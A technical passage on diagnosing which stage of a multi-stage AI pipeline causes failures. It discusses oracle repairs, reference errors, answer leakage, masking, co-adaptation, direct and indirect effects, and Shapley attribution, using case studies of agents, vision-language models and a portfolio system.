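Without annotations or a simulator, researchers can ask a stronger model for the correct output, as Yoon and Kim did for their customer-service agent. This is possible for almost any stage that outputs text, but it puts all three premises at risk. The stronger model may make mistakes, work out the final answer and include it in the message, or write more clearly than the stage it replaces. A gain would still show that a better message helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from correcting the stage's errors. People could check a sample of the supplied messages to estimate how common each problem is.

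### Errors in the reference

Expert records contain errors too. *Zugwise* (Trippen, 2026) describes software that reconstructs chess games from players' handwritten scoresheets. An operator used it to transcribe 45 tournament games, and an experienced transcriber independently typed up the same sheets. The two records matched move for move in 34 games. A check of the disagreements against the original sheets found errors in both records, though never in both at the same disputed move.

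If a researcher had used the expert's record as the oracle, some "repairs" would have replaced correct moves with wrong ones. The measured gain would then be smaller than the true one. If the errors fall on typical items,

measured gain = true gain − e × (accuracy with a correct reference − accuracy with a wrong one),

where e is the share of items with a wrong reference. Suppose a system scores 60% with a stage's own output, 90% with a correct replacement and 20% with a wrong one. The true gain is 30 points. If 10% of the references are wrong, the measured gain is 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 23 points.

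Long outputs need an especially accurate reference. Trippen calculates that a record with 99% of its moves right would contain an average of 0.8 errors in a game of 80 moves, counting both players' moves. If the errors were independent, about 55% of games (1 − 0.99^80) would contain at least one. An error can also affect everything after it, because a wrong but legal move puts a piece on the wrong square, and software that checks only for legality then reads the later moves against a false position.

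Errors that the reference shares with the answer key can inflate the measured gain. Suppose an annotator misreads a name in a document and copies the mistake into both the reference and the answer key. The repaired system repeats the wrong name, and the researcher counts it as correct. Trippen's comparison would have missed such errors, because nobody independently checked the moves on which the two records agreed.

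### Leakage

Leakage is information about the final answer that a supplied output contains but a perfect stage's output would not. It can enter when someone writes a repair or chooses which repair to keep.

*CausalFlow*, the method that replaces single steps in failed agent runs, involves both. For each step, a language model receives the step, its context and feedback on the failure, and writes three corrected versions. The step counts as responsible for the failure if at least one version turns the run into a success. Across four benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

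If the feedback contains the correct final answer, the model can write it into the step it is repairing. A step that should set up "12 × 8" might become "the total is 96", so the later steps only have to copy the number. A researcher can test for this by regenerating the repairs without showing the model the reference answer. A lower success rate would show that the repairs depended on it. Some of that dependence may be legitimate, since knowing the answer can help a model find a mistake. To tell the difference, someone has to read the repaired steps and check whether they contain anything a perfect step would not.

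The second source of leakage remains even when the answer is hidden from the model, because keeping a repair that leads to the right answer uses that answer to choose the repair. Suppose each rewritten step had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three versions of one step, and 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, with three versions of each of five steps. A suitable control would rerun the unedited steps equally often and count successes by the same rule.

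*CausalFlow* favors small edits, and the repaired steps stayed close to the originals. This is evidence against wholesale rewriting of the solution, but changing a single number can reveal an answer.

The selection also affects the accuracy figures. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, *CausalFlow*'s agent solved 75.0% before repair and 88.1% afterwards. The method repaired only runs already marked as failures and kept only the repairs it classified as successful. Someone using the agent on new problems would have no answer key to identify the failures or check the repairs. For GSM8K and two of the other benchmarks, the method also predicted the outcome of a repaired run instead of rerunning the later steps. Errors in those predictions would change the reported repair rates.

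### Two repairs on sixteen images

Xu, Li and Ma (2026), in *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?*, took more care to keep the final answer out of their repairs. Each of their 72 items has sixteen synthetic images and a question. One image is a codebook that gives a two-letter code for each of five colors and five head shapes. Another shows two target characters holding different objects, and the remaining fourteen show other characters. The model must find the targets by the objects they hold, identify their colors and head shapes, look up the codes, and write the two code names in the right order. For example, if blue is "KO" and triangle is "MI", a blue character with a triangular head is "KO-MI". The codes change with every item, so a model can't learn them in advance.

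Xu and colleagues tested two repairs, separately and together. One supplied the whole codebook as text but did not mark the relevant entries, so the model still had to find the characters. The other described the targets in sentences such as "The character holding the cup is blue and has a triangle head." These descriptions contained no codes, so the model still had to read the codebook. All sixteen images remained in the input.

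The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 5, with extended thinking turned off for Claude. Each model answered every item under all four conditions, which gives 216 answers per condition. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both code names correctly on a line beginning "Final answer:".

| | Without codebook text | With codebook text |
|---|---|---|
| Without target descriptions | 42.6% | 36.6% |
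| With target descriptions | 97.2% | 100% |

Target descriptions alone raised accuracy by 54.6 points (95% interval 46.3 to 63.0). They corrected 119 wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong. The models that did worst without the descriptions gained the most. Accuracy rose by 75.0 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 52.8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 36.1 for GPT-4.1.

#### The six-point loss

Supplying a correct codebook appeared to lower accuracy by 6.0 points, mostly because fewer answers followed the required format. With the codebook text, the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 88.9% to 50.0% for Claude and from 79.2% to 58.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1 always followed the format.

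| | Right code names | Right code names in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Without codebook text | 99 of 216 | 92 of 216 |
| With codebook text | 100 of 216 | 79 of 216 |

When only content was scored, the codebook text added one correct answer overall. GPT-4.1 got four fewer right with it and the other two models together got five more, but differences this small could easily be chance. Format had much less effect on the result for target descriptions, which still raised accuracy by 52.3 points when Xu and colleagues scored only the code names.

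The lack of a gain from the codebook text does not by itself prove that the models could read the codebook image. A model that has identified the wrong characters will look up the wrong codes even if it can read the codebook clearly. The runs with target descriptions are better evidence, because the models answered 97.2% correctly using only the image of the codebook. Adding the text raised that by the remaining 2.8 points, to 100%.

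#### Five operations in one repair

The 54.6-point gain shows that the models had trouble somewhere between receiving the images and determining what the two targets looked like, but it doesn't show at which step. A target description replaces five steps at once: locating the objects, picking out the characters holding them, recognizing those characters' colors and head shapes, keeping each character's features together, and putting the two characters in order.

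In a separate test on 36 of the items, Xu and colleagues asked the models to describe the two targets directly, without using any codes. The models got both descriptions completely right in 49.1% of cases and got 72.9% of the individual colors and shapes right. They never described both targets correctly but in the wrong order, so keeping track of the order was probably not the main difficulty.

Misperceiving a character is harder to distinguish from choosing the wrong one. The characters in each item cover every combination of four colors and four head shapes exactly once, so a model that describes a blue triangle as a blue circle may have misjudged the shape or accurately described the blue circle in another image. Xu and colleagues suggest finer repairs that would supply only the objects' locations, the selected characters, their features without the order, or the order alone. Giving the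 locations but not the features, for instance, would show how well the models recognize a character without having to find it.

#### Text beside the images

The three models read the images and answer the question in a single call, so the researchers had no message between stages to overwrite. Instead, they added the correct description and left the images in place. A model could still have relied on its own reading of the images, but an accuracy of 97.2% suggests that this rarely caused a wrong answer.

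The added text came immediately before the question, where information may be easier for a model to use than it is among sixteen images. The gain therefore combines the effect of correcting what the model got wrong with the effect of making what it could already see easier to use.

The separate test suggests that the second effect may be real. It covered 108 cases, 36 items for each of three models. In 53 cases, the model described both targets correctly when asked, but in 12 of those it gave the wrong code names when it had to do the whole task without help. These 12 are about a fifth of the 54 failures on the same items. Some may be lookup errors or chance, but in others the model may have been able to identify the characters but not used that information in the longer task.

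Xu and colleagues propose two controls: adding irrelevant text of matching form, and placing the descriptions further from the question. The codebook text already provides a partial control. It also came just before the question and brought almost no gain, so extra text in that position evidently doesn't help by itself. A more direct test would replace the correct description with each model's own description of the targets, including its mistakes. If accuracy rose, the gain would have to come from stating the information in text, since the model would have received no new facts.

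If the models' own descriptions helped, an engineer's easiest improvement might be to have a model write down what it sees before it answers. If they didn't, the engineer would need a model that is better at finding and recognizing the right characters. The gain may also depend on the number of images, because a correct description spares the model a search through them. Every item had sixteen images, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain would remain with only two or three.

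## Why a repair can fail, and why the stage at fault may be the wrong one to fix

A repair can raise final performance only if later stages use the corrected output. Masking occurs when a downstream stage ignores or discards an upstream change, so the change doesn't affect the final output. The repair then brings no gain, even if the original output was badly wrong and a different downstream stage could have used the correct one well.

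### Masking in a portfolio agent

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, examined an agent that divides money among ten assets once a month. It contains no language model. It trades in a simulated market that moves between three hidden conditions, called regimes: bull, stagnation and crisis. Three of its stages matter here:

- **Detector:** estimates the current regime from past returns.
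- **Generator:** uses that estimate to produce 512 scenarios of future returns.
- **Allocator:** chooses a portfolio that does well across the scenarios, within limits on each holding and on monthly trading.

The agent's score is its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the volatility of returns.

The detector was poor, and the share of crisis days it recognized fell from 54% to 7% as extreme returns became more common. The simulator records the true regime, so Alzahrani could give the generator that instead of the detector's estimate. Over 16 simulated markets, this repair changed the Sharpe ratio by +0.041, with a 95% interval of ±0.153.

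The generator passed on little of what it received, so an engineer might conclude too quickly that the detector is good enough. Average returns in bull and crisis periods, added up over the ten assets, differed by 313 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In the generator's scenarios they differed by only 90, or 29% of the true gap, even when the generator had the true regime.

Alzahrani then bypassed the generator and gave the allocator past returns from the same regime. Over ten markets, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141. Both runs used the true regime, so the experiments cover only three of the four combinations of regime input and return source.

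| Source of the regime | Generator in use | Generator bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Starting point | Not tested |
| Simulator's record | No detectable change | Sharpe ratio 0.68 higher than with the generator |

The empty cell would show whether the detector matters. If the agent scored about 1.1 there, the detector's estimates would be good enough for an allocator with good scenarios. If it scored about 0.5, better detection would help a lot once someone had fixed the generator. Alzahrani therefore classes the claim that better detection wouldn't help as "unresolved" rather than "unsupported", the verdict for claims that conflict with the evidence. The interval is also wide enough to include a gain of 0.19 with the existing generator.

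The bypass gives firmer evidence because it produced a gain, which can't occur unless the later stages use what they receive. But the bypass does more than restore the lost regime signal, because past returns also differ from the generator's scenarios in how often extreme losses occur and how assets move together. And in this market, returns within a regime always follow the same pattern, so past returns are an almost ideal forecast, which they wouldn't be in a real market.

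A more direct check for masking is to give a stage two very different inputs and see whether its output changes. Alzahrani did this with the allocator, which had also been suspected as the faulty stage. Switching from bull to crisis scenarios changed the allocator's portfolio slightly more than it changed the ideal policy's, and in a similar direction. The allocator could evidently respond to the regime when the scenarios reflected it.

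### How the available actions limit headroom

Headroom depends on what the system can do with a correct output. Similarly, a perfect rain forecast is little help to someone who has no umbrella and has to go out anyway. Alzahrani writes J*(I, A) for the best performance possible with information I and a set of actions A. More information or more actions cannot lower this value, because a policy doesn't have to use them.

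Alzahrani measured the value of knowing the regime by calculating how four policies performed in 24 simulated markets. The policies were built from two standard portfolios, one with equal amounts of every asset and one with the lowest possible variance.

| Policy | Knows the regime | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed mix of the two standard portfolios | No | 0.78 |
| Switching between the two standard portfolios | Yes | 0.84 |
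| A separate portfolio for each regime | Yes | 1.06 |
| Best sequence of portfolios in hindsight | Yes | 1.28 |

Perfect knowledge of the regime gained 0.07 ± 0.08 over the fixed mix when the policy could only switch between two portfolios, and 0.28 ± 0.08 when each regime had its own portfolio. A researcher who had tested only the switching policy might have concluded that the regime hardly matters.

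Part of the larger gain may come from the freedom to choose better portfolios, since the fixed mix could use only the two standard ones. The best fixed portfolio of any composition would be a fairer reference. The gain also depends on the choice of score, because the switching policy had a larger worst loss than the fixed mix. Compared with a fixed mix of equal worst loss, its gain was 0.18 instead of 0.07.

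The same limit applies to language-model agents. If a customer-service agent has no tool for changing an address, it can't change the address even with a perfect reading of the customer's request.

### A better generator without better decisions

Alzahrani also tried to improve the generator. The new version took more steps to produce each scenario and was trained on more examples of crises. The gap between its bull and crisis returns grew from 47% of the true size to 186%. (The 47% figure differs from the earlier 29% because it comes from a separately trained version.) The pattern of the gap across assets also came much closer to the true one, with cosine similarity rising from 0.59 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

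Across six markets, the Sharpe ratio changed by +0.075 ± 0.174. The improved generator scored 0.63, while simply resampling past returns from the same regime had scored 0.85.

The improvement in the generator is debatable, because the repaired version overshot the true gap between regimes. If the true gap is 3 points and a generator produces 6, its error is as large as if it had produced no gap. Alzahrani measured this error relative to the size of the true gap, and it grew from 0.82 to 1.18 after the repair. A generator that produced no gap would have an error of 1. The stage improved on two of its own metrics and got worse on a third. With only six markets, the effect on decisions could be a moderate gain or a small loss.

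Some methods for choosing components nevertheless rely on stage scores. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes, for the sake of analysis, that a system's performance always rises with the performance of each module. A stricter version predicts the accuracy of the whole system by multiplying the stages' separate accuracies. *Atlas* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) tested this on a retrieval pipeline with 72 combinations of models and settings. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of only 0.295, and none of the predicted top five combinations was in the actual top five. In a larger workflow with a router and a feedback loop, the correlation was 0.068.

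This doesn't refute the weaker assumption, since performance could rise with every stage's quality without being a product of separate scores. But Gravara and colleagues predicted the rankings far better by measuring how the quality of one stage's output affected that of the next. The correlations rose to 0.947 for the retrieval pipeline and 0.882 for the larger workflow, so the separate scores evidently lacked information about how the stages affect each other.

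### Total, direct and indirect effects

A correction to one stage may reach the final output by several routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines how to separate them by changing one variable while holding another at the value it would otherwise have had.

Suppose a pipeline extracts facts from a problem, sets up a calculation, and then answers using both. After correcting the facts, a researcher re-runs the answering stage, and can either re-run the set-up stage first or keep its original output.

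| Facts | Calculation | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 50% |
| Corrected | Frozen at the original | 55% |
| Original | Copied from the run with corrected facts | 60% |
| Corrected | Re-run with the corrected facts | 80% |

- **Total effect:** 80 − 50 = 30 points. Everything after the facts runs again, as in an ordinary repair.
- **Natural direct effect:** 55 − 50 = 5 points. The facts change, but each item keeps its original calculation.
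- **Natural indirect effect:** 60 − 50 = 10 points. The facts stay the same, but each item gets the calculation that corrected facts would have led to.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 15 points, half of the total. In a linear system they would sum to the total, but here the other 15 points appear only when the facts and the calculation both improve. Pearl shows that the total always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change restores the original calculation in the fully corrected run, which loses 25 points, so the total is 5 − (−25) = 30.

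A controlled direct effect instead holds the intermediate stage at one chosen value for everybody. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. With aspirin fixed at a positive dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. Masking has the same structure, since correct information may be useless with one downstream stage and valuable with another.

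To measure natural effects in a pipeline, a researcher runs each item both ways and copies outputs between the runs.

### Blame and treatment in a customer-service agent

Yoon and Kim made both comparisons on their four-part customer-service agent. One gives a module's blame score, which is its total effect, the average fall in the failure index after a repair. For the other, they corrected everything before a module, then either re-ran that module or froze its original output. The difference between these two runs corresponds to 80 − 55 in the example above, but here a negative difference is good because the index measures failure.

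| Module | Blame score | Re-run minus frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.357 | – |
| Planner | 0.817 | −0.693 |
| Router | 1.018 | −1.014 |
| Response generator | 0.589 | −0.589 |

These figures are for GPT-4o-mini on 500 retail tasks. The router, which picks the tool to call, also had the highest blame score with two other models and on a set of airline tasks.

Yoon and Kim then tried to fix one module at a time by adding five corrections to its prompt. Each correction showed an input, the module's wrong output, and the oracle's output. They chose the most severe errors from the 500 tasks and tested the new prompts on separate tasks.

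| Change in failure index | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-32b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections added to query rewriter | −0.191 | −0.402 | −0.659 |
| Corrections added to router | +0.243 | −0.013 | +0.683 |
| Router's output replaced by the oracle's | −2.007 | −1.795 | – |

Adding corrections worked worst at the router, the module with the most blame, and best at the query rewriter, which had the least. For GPT-4o-mini, the harm at the router and the difference between the two modules remained statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons, but the improvement from the query rewriter alone did not (p = 0.086). Llama 4 Scout showed the same order, but the difference between the modules wasn't significant and corrections at the router did essentially no harm. The Qwen test used 49 tasks instead of 111, and its corrections came from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, which may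 differ from Qwen's.

Replacing the router's output directly helped far more than any change to a prompt, so the high blame score did identify a stage where correct outputs improve the index. But the score didn't show how to get the router to produce them. Yoon and Kim also had GPT-5 rewrite the router's instructions and tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, as the router, and neither made a noticeable difference.

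#### How the index rewards a replacement

The failure index overstates what the replacement achieved. It adds up the ratings of all four modules, and the judge rates each module by comparing its output with the oracle's. Replacing the router's output with the oracle's should therefore bring the router's rating close to zero, whether or not the customer gets a better reply. A single module with a severity of 0.95 adds −log(0.05), or 3.0, to the index, more than the whole gain of 2.007.

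The response generator is the clearest example of this. It comes last, so replacing its output can't affect any other module, and its blame score of 0.589 consists entirely of its own rating. The other scores mix a module's own errors with the effects of those errors on later modules. A module may rank high mainly because its output looks least like the oracle's.

Yoon and Kim checked the index against a simpler measure, whether the agent's first tool matched the oracle's. On GPT-4o-mini's test tasks, the index averaged 1.87 when the tool matched and 4.69 when it didn't. But the index includes the router's rating, and one severe rating is enough to produce a gap that large. A more independent check would be whether the agent completed the customer's request.

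The oracle is itself a language model, so a reasonable choice of tool can count as an error if it differs from the oracle's. The judge's ratings of the router are also uncertain. When a second judge, GPT-4o, rated 50 of the tasks, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.772 over all modules but 0.128 for the router. Yoon and Kim explain that most of the router's ratings were bunched near 0.95, which lowers alpha even when judges roughly agree. GPT-4o also placed more blame on the router than on the query rewriter in 42 of the 50 tasks, which supports the ranking of those two modules. The size of the difference remains doubtful because the index magnifies small disagreements at the top of the scale, where a severity of 0.90 adds 2.3 to the index and a severity of 0.95 adds 3.0.

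### Co-adaptation as an explanation

Co-adaptation means a downstream stage is fitted to the usual errors of the stage before it. Suppose the extraction stage in the arithmetic pipeline always reports one box too few, and an engineer has made the set-up stage add one. For 12 boxes of 8 pens, the extraction stage reports 11 boxes, the set-up stage writes "12 × 8", and the answer is 96. If someone corrects the extraction stage, the set-up stage writes "13 × 8" and the answer becomes 104.

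Yoon and Kim propose that something similar happened in their agent. They call the fit between modules a "Linguistic Contract" and suggest that corrections to the router broke it, while corrections to the query rewriter changed only wording that later modules could handle. To measure co-adaptation, they calculated the share of tasks where re-running the router on corrected input gave a lower failure index than freezing it. The share was 98.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 96.0% for Qwen3-32b, the two models where corrections to the router did harm, and 0% for Llama 4 Scout, where they didn't. They regard this as preliminary support, since a pattern across three models can't establish a cause.

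The measure is a weak test of the explanation. A low index after re-running means the router did better with clean input than with its original input, as any competent module should. A module fitted to its predecessor's errors should do worse with clean input, but GPT-4o-mini's router did so on only 2 of 500 tasks and its planner on 40.

The measure also covers the wrong pair of modules. It shows how the router responds to changes in the query rewriter and planner. If correcting the router broke a contract, the module affected would be the response generator, which comes after the router.

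The measure is also not independent of blame. For GPT-4o-mini, the re-run-minus-frozen figures are close to the blame scores with the sign reversed: −1.014 against 1.018 for the router, and −0.589 against 0.589 for the response generator. If a module produces nearly perfect output once its input is clean, both figures mostly reflect how bad its original output was. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that an independent measure is needed. The match does not hold for Llama 4 Scout, whose router had a blame score of 1.564 but no tasks that counted towards the measure.

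#### A simpler explanation

The corrections may simply have made the router worse at choosing tools. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks where the first tool matched the oracle's fell from 37.8% (42 tasks) to 33.3% (37 tasks). With Qwen3-32b, it fell from 44.9% (22 tasks) to 24.5% (12 tasks). The router chooses the tool before the response generator runs, so a misfit between the two can't explain this drop.

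On GPT-4o-mini, the index was about 2.81 points higher when the tool choice was wrong. Five more wrong choices in 111 tasks would therefore raise the average by about 0.13, roughly half of the observed increase of 0.243. If the gap was similar for Qwen, ten more wrong choices in 49 tasks would raise its average by about 0.57, most of the observed increase of 0.683. The rest could come from wrong details in the tool calls, from the response generator, or from chance.

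The choice of examples might explain why the router got worse. On the 500 tasks that supplied the corrections, GPT-4o-mini's first tool matched the oracle's 97.6% of the time. Its five most severe errors were all choices of the wrong tool, so the corrections illustrated a rare mistake and may have drawn the router towards the tools they mentioned. The router behaved very differently on the test tasks, where its first tool matched only 37.8% of the time.

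The benefits of correcting the query rewriter also need careful interpretation. With GPT-4o-mini, seven more tasks had a matching tool, enough to account for nearly all of the 0.191 improvement. With Qwen, the index improved by 0.659 although the number of matching tools stayed the same. Examples of the oracle's rewrites could have made Qwen's rewrites resemble them, which would lower the index even if the agent acted no better.

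Yoon and Kim also compared how much the final replies changed. On one measure of text similarity, the replies scored 0.837 against the originals after corrections to the router and 0.839 after corrections to the query rewriter. They infer that the direction of a change matters more than its size. This fits co-adaptation and the simpler explanation equally well, because a reply about the wrong tool and a reply about the right one can differ from the original by the same amount.

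A better test of co-adaptation would keep the router's output correct and evaluate only the response generator. There would be good evidence that the response generator had been fitted to the router's faults if it did worse with correct tool calls than with the usual faulty ones, then recovered after an engineer adjusted its prompt for the correct calls.

### When a real improvement makes the system worse

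Engineers can remove co-adaptation by retraining the downstream stages after improving an upstream one. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) did this and found that an improvement could still lower final performance. The system in the paper detects cars and pedestrians using a pair of cameras. One model estimates depth from the two images, and separate models use those estimates to find the objects.

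The improved depth model had an average error of 1.21, down from 1.28. The researchers retrained the detectors for each depth model and also tested them with perfect depth. The table gives average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, for one type of detector.

| Depth supplied | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.91 | 34.42 |
| Improved model | 38.75 | 27.64 |
| Perfect depth | 68.06 | 55.19 |

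Perfect depth raised the score for cars by 28 points, yet a depth model with a lower average error lowered the system's score by about one point. The new model was more accurate for objects within 20 meters but less accurate beyond that. Most cars are far away, so the errors that matter for finding them grew even though the average error fell. Wu and colleagues call this a loss mismatch, meaning that the upstream model is scored on something other than what the next stage needs.

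The pedestrian result had a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new depth estimates were better, but the detector was also trained on distant pedestrians. Wu and colleagues suggest that the noisier depth estimates at long range made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, replacing the original depth model with the improved one raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

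They also describe a case in which the errors of two upstream models cancel out. If one model stops making errors, nothing offsets the other's, so in such systems the best version of one stage depends on the faults of another.

### A perfect output and an achievable fix

An oracle corrects only the wrong outputs, but a real fix, such as a new prompt or model, affects every item and may spoil outputs that were already correct.

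Suppose a router is right on 60 of 100 tasks, and a task succeeds only if the router is right. A query rewriter causes another 10 tasks to fail. The prompt changes in the table have mixed results.

| Stage | Gain with perfect output | Corrected by new prompt | Spoiled by new prompt | Gain with new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 40 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Query rewriter | 10 | 6 | 1 | +5 |

The router has four times the headroom, but the engineer should use the new prompt for the query rewriter. A different fix for the router, such as a rule that checks the tool against the request, might still be the best investment of all. The value of working on a stage therefore depends on the method as well as the stage. Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-MAP*, define it for a particular method of improvement as

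value of improving stage i = average of (loss of the original system − loss after applying the method to stage i),

where the loss is 1 minus the final score. Headroom is the special case in which the method is replacement by an oracle.

Mao and colleagues tested how well the blame assigned to an agent predicts the gain from optimizing its prompt, using six workflows for coding, question answering and mathematics. They optimized each agent's prompt in turn and measured the gain. Choosing an agent at random gained 1.85 percentage points on average, while choosing the agent with the most blame gained between 1.96 and 3.30 points, depending on which of six methods assigned the blame. The correlation between the ranking by blame and the ranking by actual gain ranged from −0.026 to 0.710, so blame was a useful guide with some methods and nearly useless with others. The six methods differ from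 Yoon and Kim's procedure, so the results don't show how well oracle replacement would have done.

The alternative in the same study is to test small changes before making a large one. The method writes up to ten variations of an agent's prompt, runs the whole system with each, and ranks agents by how much the final loss changes. The average gain was 3.81 points, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Even including these trials, the method used 74% fewer tokens on the model running the workflow than optimizing every agent did.

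A strong response to prompt changes doesn't guarantee that an agent has room to improve, because the score counts harmful changes as well as helpful ones. Using the score to find room for improvement means assuming that if one change to a prompt raises the loss, the opposite change would lower it. If a prompt is already close to the best possible, every change could raise the loss. An engineer can guard against this by testing the actual fix on separate items and counting the answers it spoils as well as those it corrects.

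## Combining knockout and repair when stages interact

A knockout and a repair of the same stage can both be compared with the system running normally. Let f be the system's accuracy with the stage knocked out, d its accuracy as deployed, and c its accuracy with the stage repaired, all on the same items. Then

knockout loss = d − f

repair gain = c − d.

The loss from knocking out a stage measures how much the stage currently contributes, and the gain from repairing it measures how much its errors lower the final score. For the grounding stage of EVA, one of the video agents that Gong and colleagues tested, the loss was 5.0 points and the gain was 12.5 points.

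| Knockout loss | Repair gain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The stage works well, and the final answer depends on it |
| Large | Large | The stage is useful but often wrong |
| Small | Large | The stage contributes little now, but a correct output would help |
| Small | Small | Later stages ignore the output, replace it or can't use it |

A perfect stage has d = c, and a stage that is useless in its present form has d = f. An engineer who has run only the knockout might delete the useless stage, but a better version could be valuable if c is well above d.

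The three values don't always rise from f to d to c. A stage can lower accuracy, as the first stage seemed to do in the Llama pipeline of Bu and colleagues. Repairing a stage can also lower accuracy if later stages have adapted to its usual errors. Neither f nor c is a fixed property of the stage, because f depends on the chosen replacement and c depends on the oracle.

### Necessity and sufficiency

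On a single item, knockout roughly tests necessity and repair roughly tests sufficiency. If removing a stage's output turns a right answer wrong, that output was necessary for the right answer. If correcting the output turns a wrong answer right, the correct output was sufficient. Both conclusions assume that the answer didn't change by chance, and they hold only given how the other stages behave on that item.

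Neither word fits an average effect, because necessity and sufficiency are all-or-nothing and an average is a matter of degree. If a knockout lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, the stage was necessary for some right answers and unnecessary for others. Provided that no answers change in the opposite direction,

share of right answers that needed the stage = (d − f) / d

share of wrong answers that a correct output fixes = (c − d) / (1 − d).

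In the example, the first share is 20/80, or a quarter. For EVA's grounding stage, the shares are about 15% and 19%. These are net figures, because a random window sometimes turns a wrong answer right and a correct window sometimes turns a right answer wrong. Calling EVA's grounding either necessary or sufficient for a correct answer would be misleading.

### When both stages must be right

Suppose stage A is right on 80% of questions and stage B on 50%, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens on 100 questions in two systems. In one, the final answer is right only if both stages are right, while in the other, one correct stage is enough.

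| Stage A | Stage B | Questions | Answer if both stages are needed | Answer if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong | Wrong |

The system that needs both stages answers 40% of the questions correctly. Repairing A raises this to 50%, a gain of 10 points, and repairing B raises it to 80%, a gain of 40. Repairing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 60, which is 10 more than the separate gains combined. The extra 10 points come from the 10 questions on which both stages were wrong, because fixing those takes both repairs.

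Knocking out either stage lowers accuracy to zero.

| Stage | f | d | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 40% | 80% |

The knockouts show that the system needs both stages, but they don't show which to improve first. The repairs show that B's errors harm the final output four times as much as A's.

Two stages interact when the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. If V is the accuracy after a given set of repairs,

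interaction = V(both) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither).

In this example, the formula gives 100 − 50 − 80 + 40 = 10 points. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) uses it to study how information from earlier and later phases of a robot's task combines. A positive value is consistent with stages that complement each other, and a negative value with stages that duplicate or suppress each other's effect.

Two stages can interact even when neither affects how well the other performs. A and B make their errors independently, but they interact because the final answer needs both. Whether there is an interaction also depends on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. Repairing both stages adds 10 percentage points more accuracy than the sum of the separate gains, so there is an interaction in differences. There is none in ratios, because repairing A multiplies accuracy by 1.25, repairing B doubles it, and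 repairing both multiplies it by 1.25 × 2 = 2.5.

Interaction estimates tend to be uncertain because they combine four measurements, each with its own error. Alzahrani found that repairing two of the portfolio generator's outputs separately raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.020 and 0.079, while repairing them together raised it by 0.221, but the interval for the interaction included zero. In the sixteen-image experiment of Xu and colleagues, the estimated interaction is +8.8 points, though some of that comes from the codebook text's effect on answer format.

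### Order effects and Shapley values

When stages interact, the gain from each repair depends on the order of the repairs. In the system that needs both stages, repairing A adds 10 points if the researcher does it first, but 20 if B is already correct.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| B, then A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 15 | 45 | 60 |

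This is why order can matter in Ng's face-recognition example, where the repairs accumulate.

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values of the two repairs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the general formula to teams of agents. For n stages, the value of stage i is

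φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S and i) − V(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other stages and |S| is the number of stages in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the stages in S come before i. With two stages, S is either empty or contains the other stage, and both fractions are 1/2. For A this gives ½ × (50 − 40) + ½ × (100 − 80) = 15, and for B it gives ½ × (80 − 40) + ½ × (100 − 50) = 45.

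Shapley values always add up to the total gain, so they are useful for dividing credit. They are less useful for deciding what to fix, because no repair in this example gains 15 or 45 points. An engineer with time to fix only one stage should compare the gains from repairing each stage alone, which are 10 points for A and 40 for B. If A is already fixed, repairing B should add another 50.

### When either stage is enough

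The other system answers correctly when at least one stage is correct. For example, A and B might search different document collections that each contain the necessary fact. The system answers 90% of questions correctly.

| Stage removed | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | |
| A | 50% | 40 points |
| B | 80% | 10 points |
| Both | 0% | 90 points |

The losses from the two single knockouts add up to 50 points, 40 fewer than the two stages provide together. The difference comes from the 40 questions that both stages get right. Either stage alone is enough for a right answer on those questions, so only removing both changes the answer.

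Repairs overlap in this system, because repairing either stage raises accuracy to 100% and repairing the other as well adds nothing. Applying the interaction formula instead to accuracy with both stages left in place, only A, only B and neither gives 90 − 80 − 50 + 0 = −40 points. The Shapley values are 60 points for A and 30 for B. A's value is the average of the 80 points it adds when it comes first and the 40 it adds when B is already there.

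On the 40 questions that both stages get right, each stage is sufficient for the right answer and neither is necessary, as with two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, give the standard measure of a cause's responsibility as

responsibility = 1 / (1 + k),
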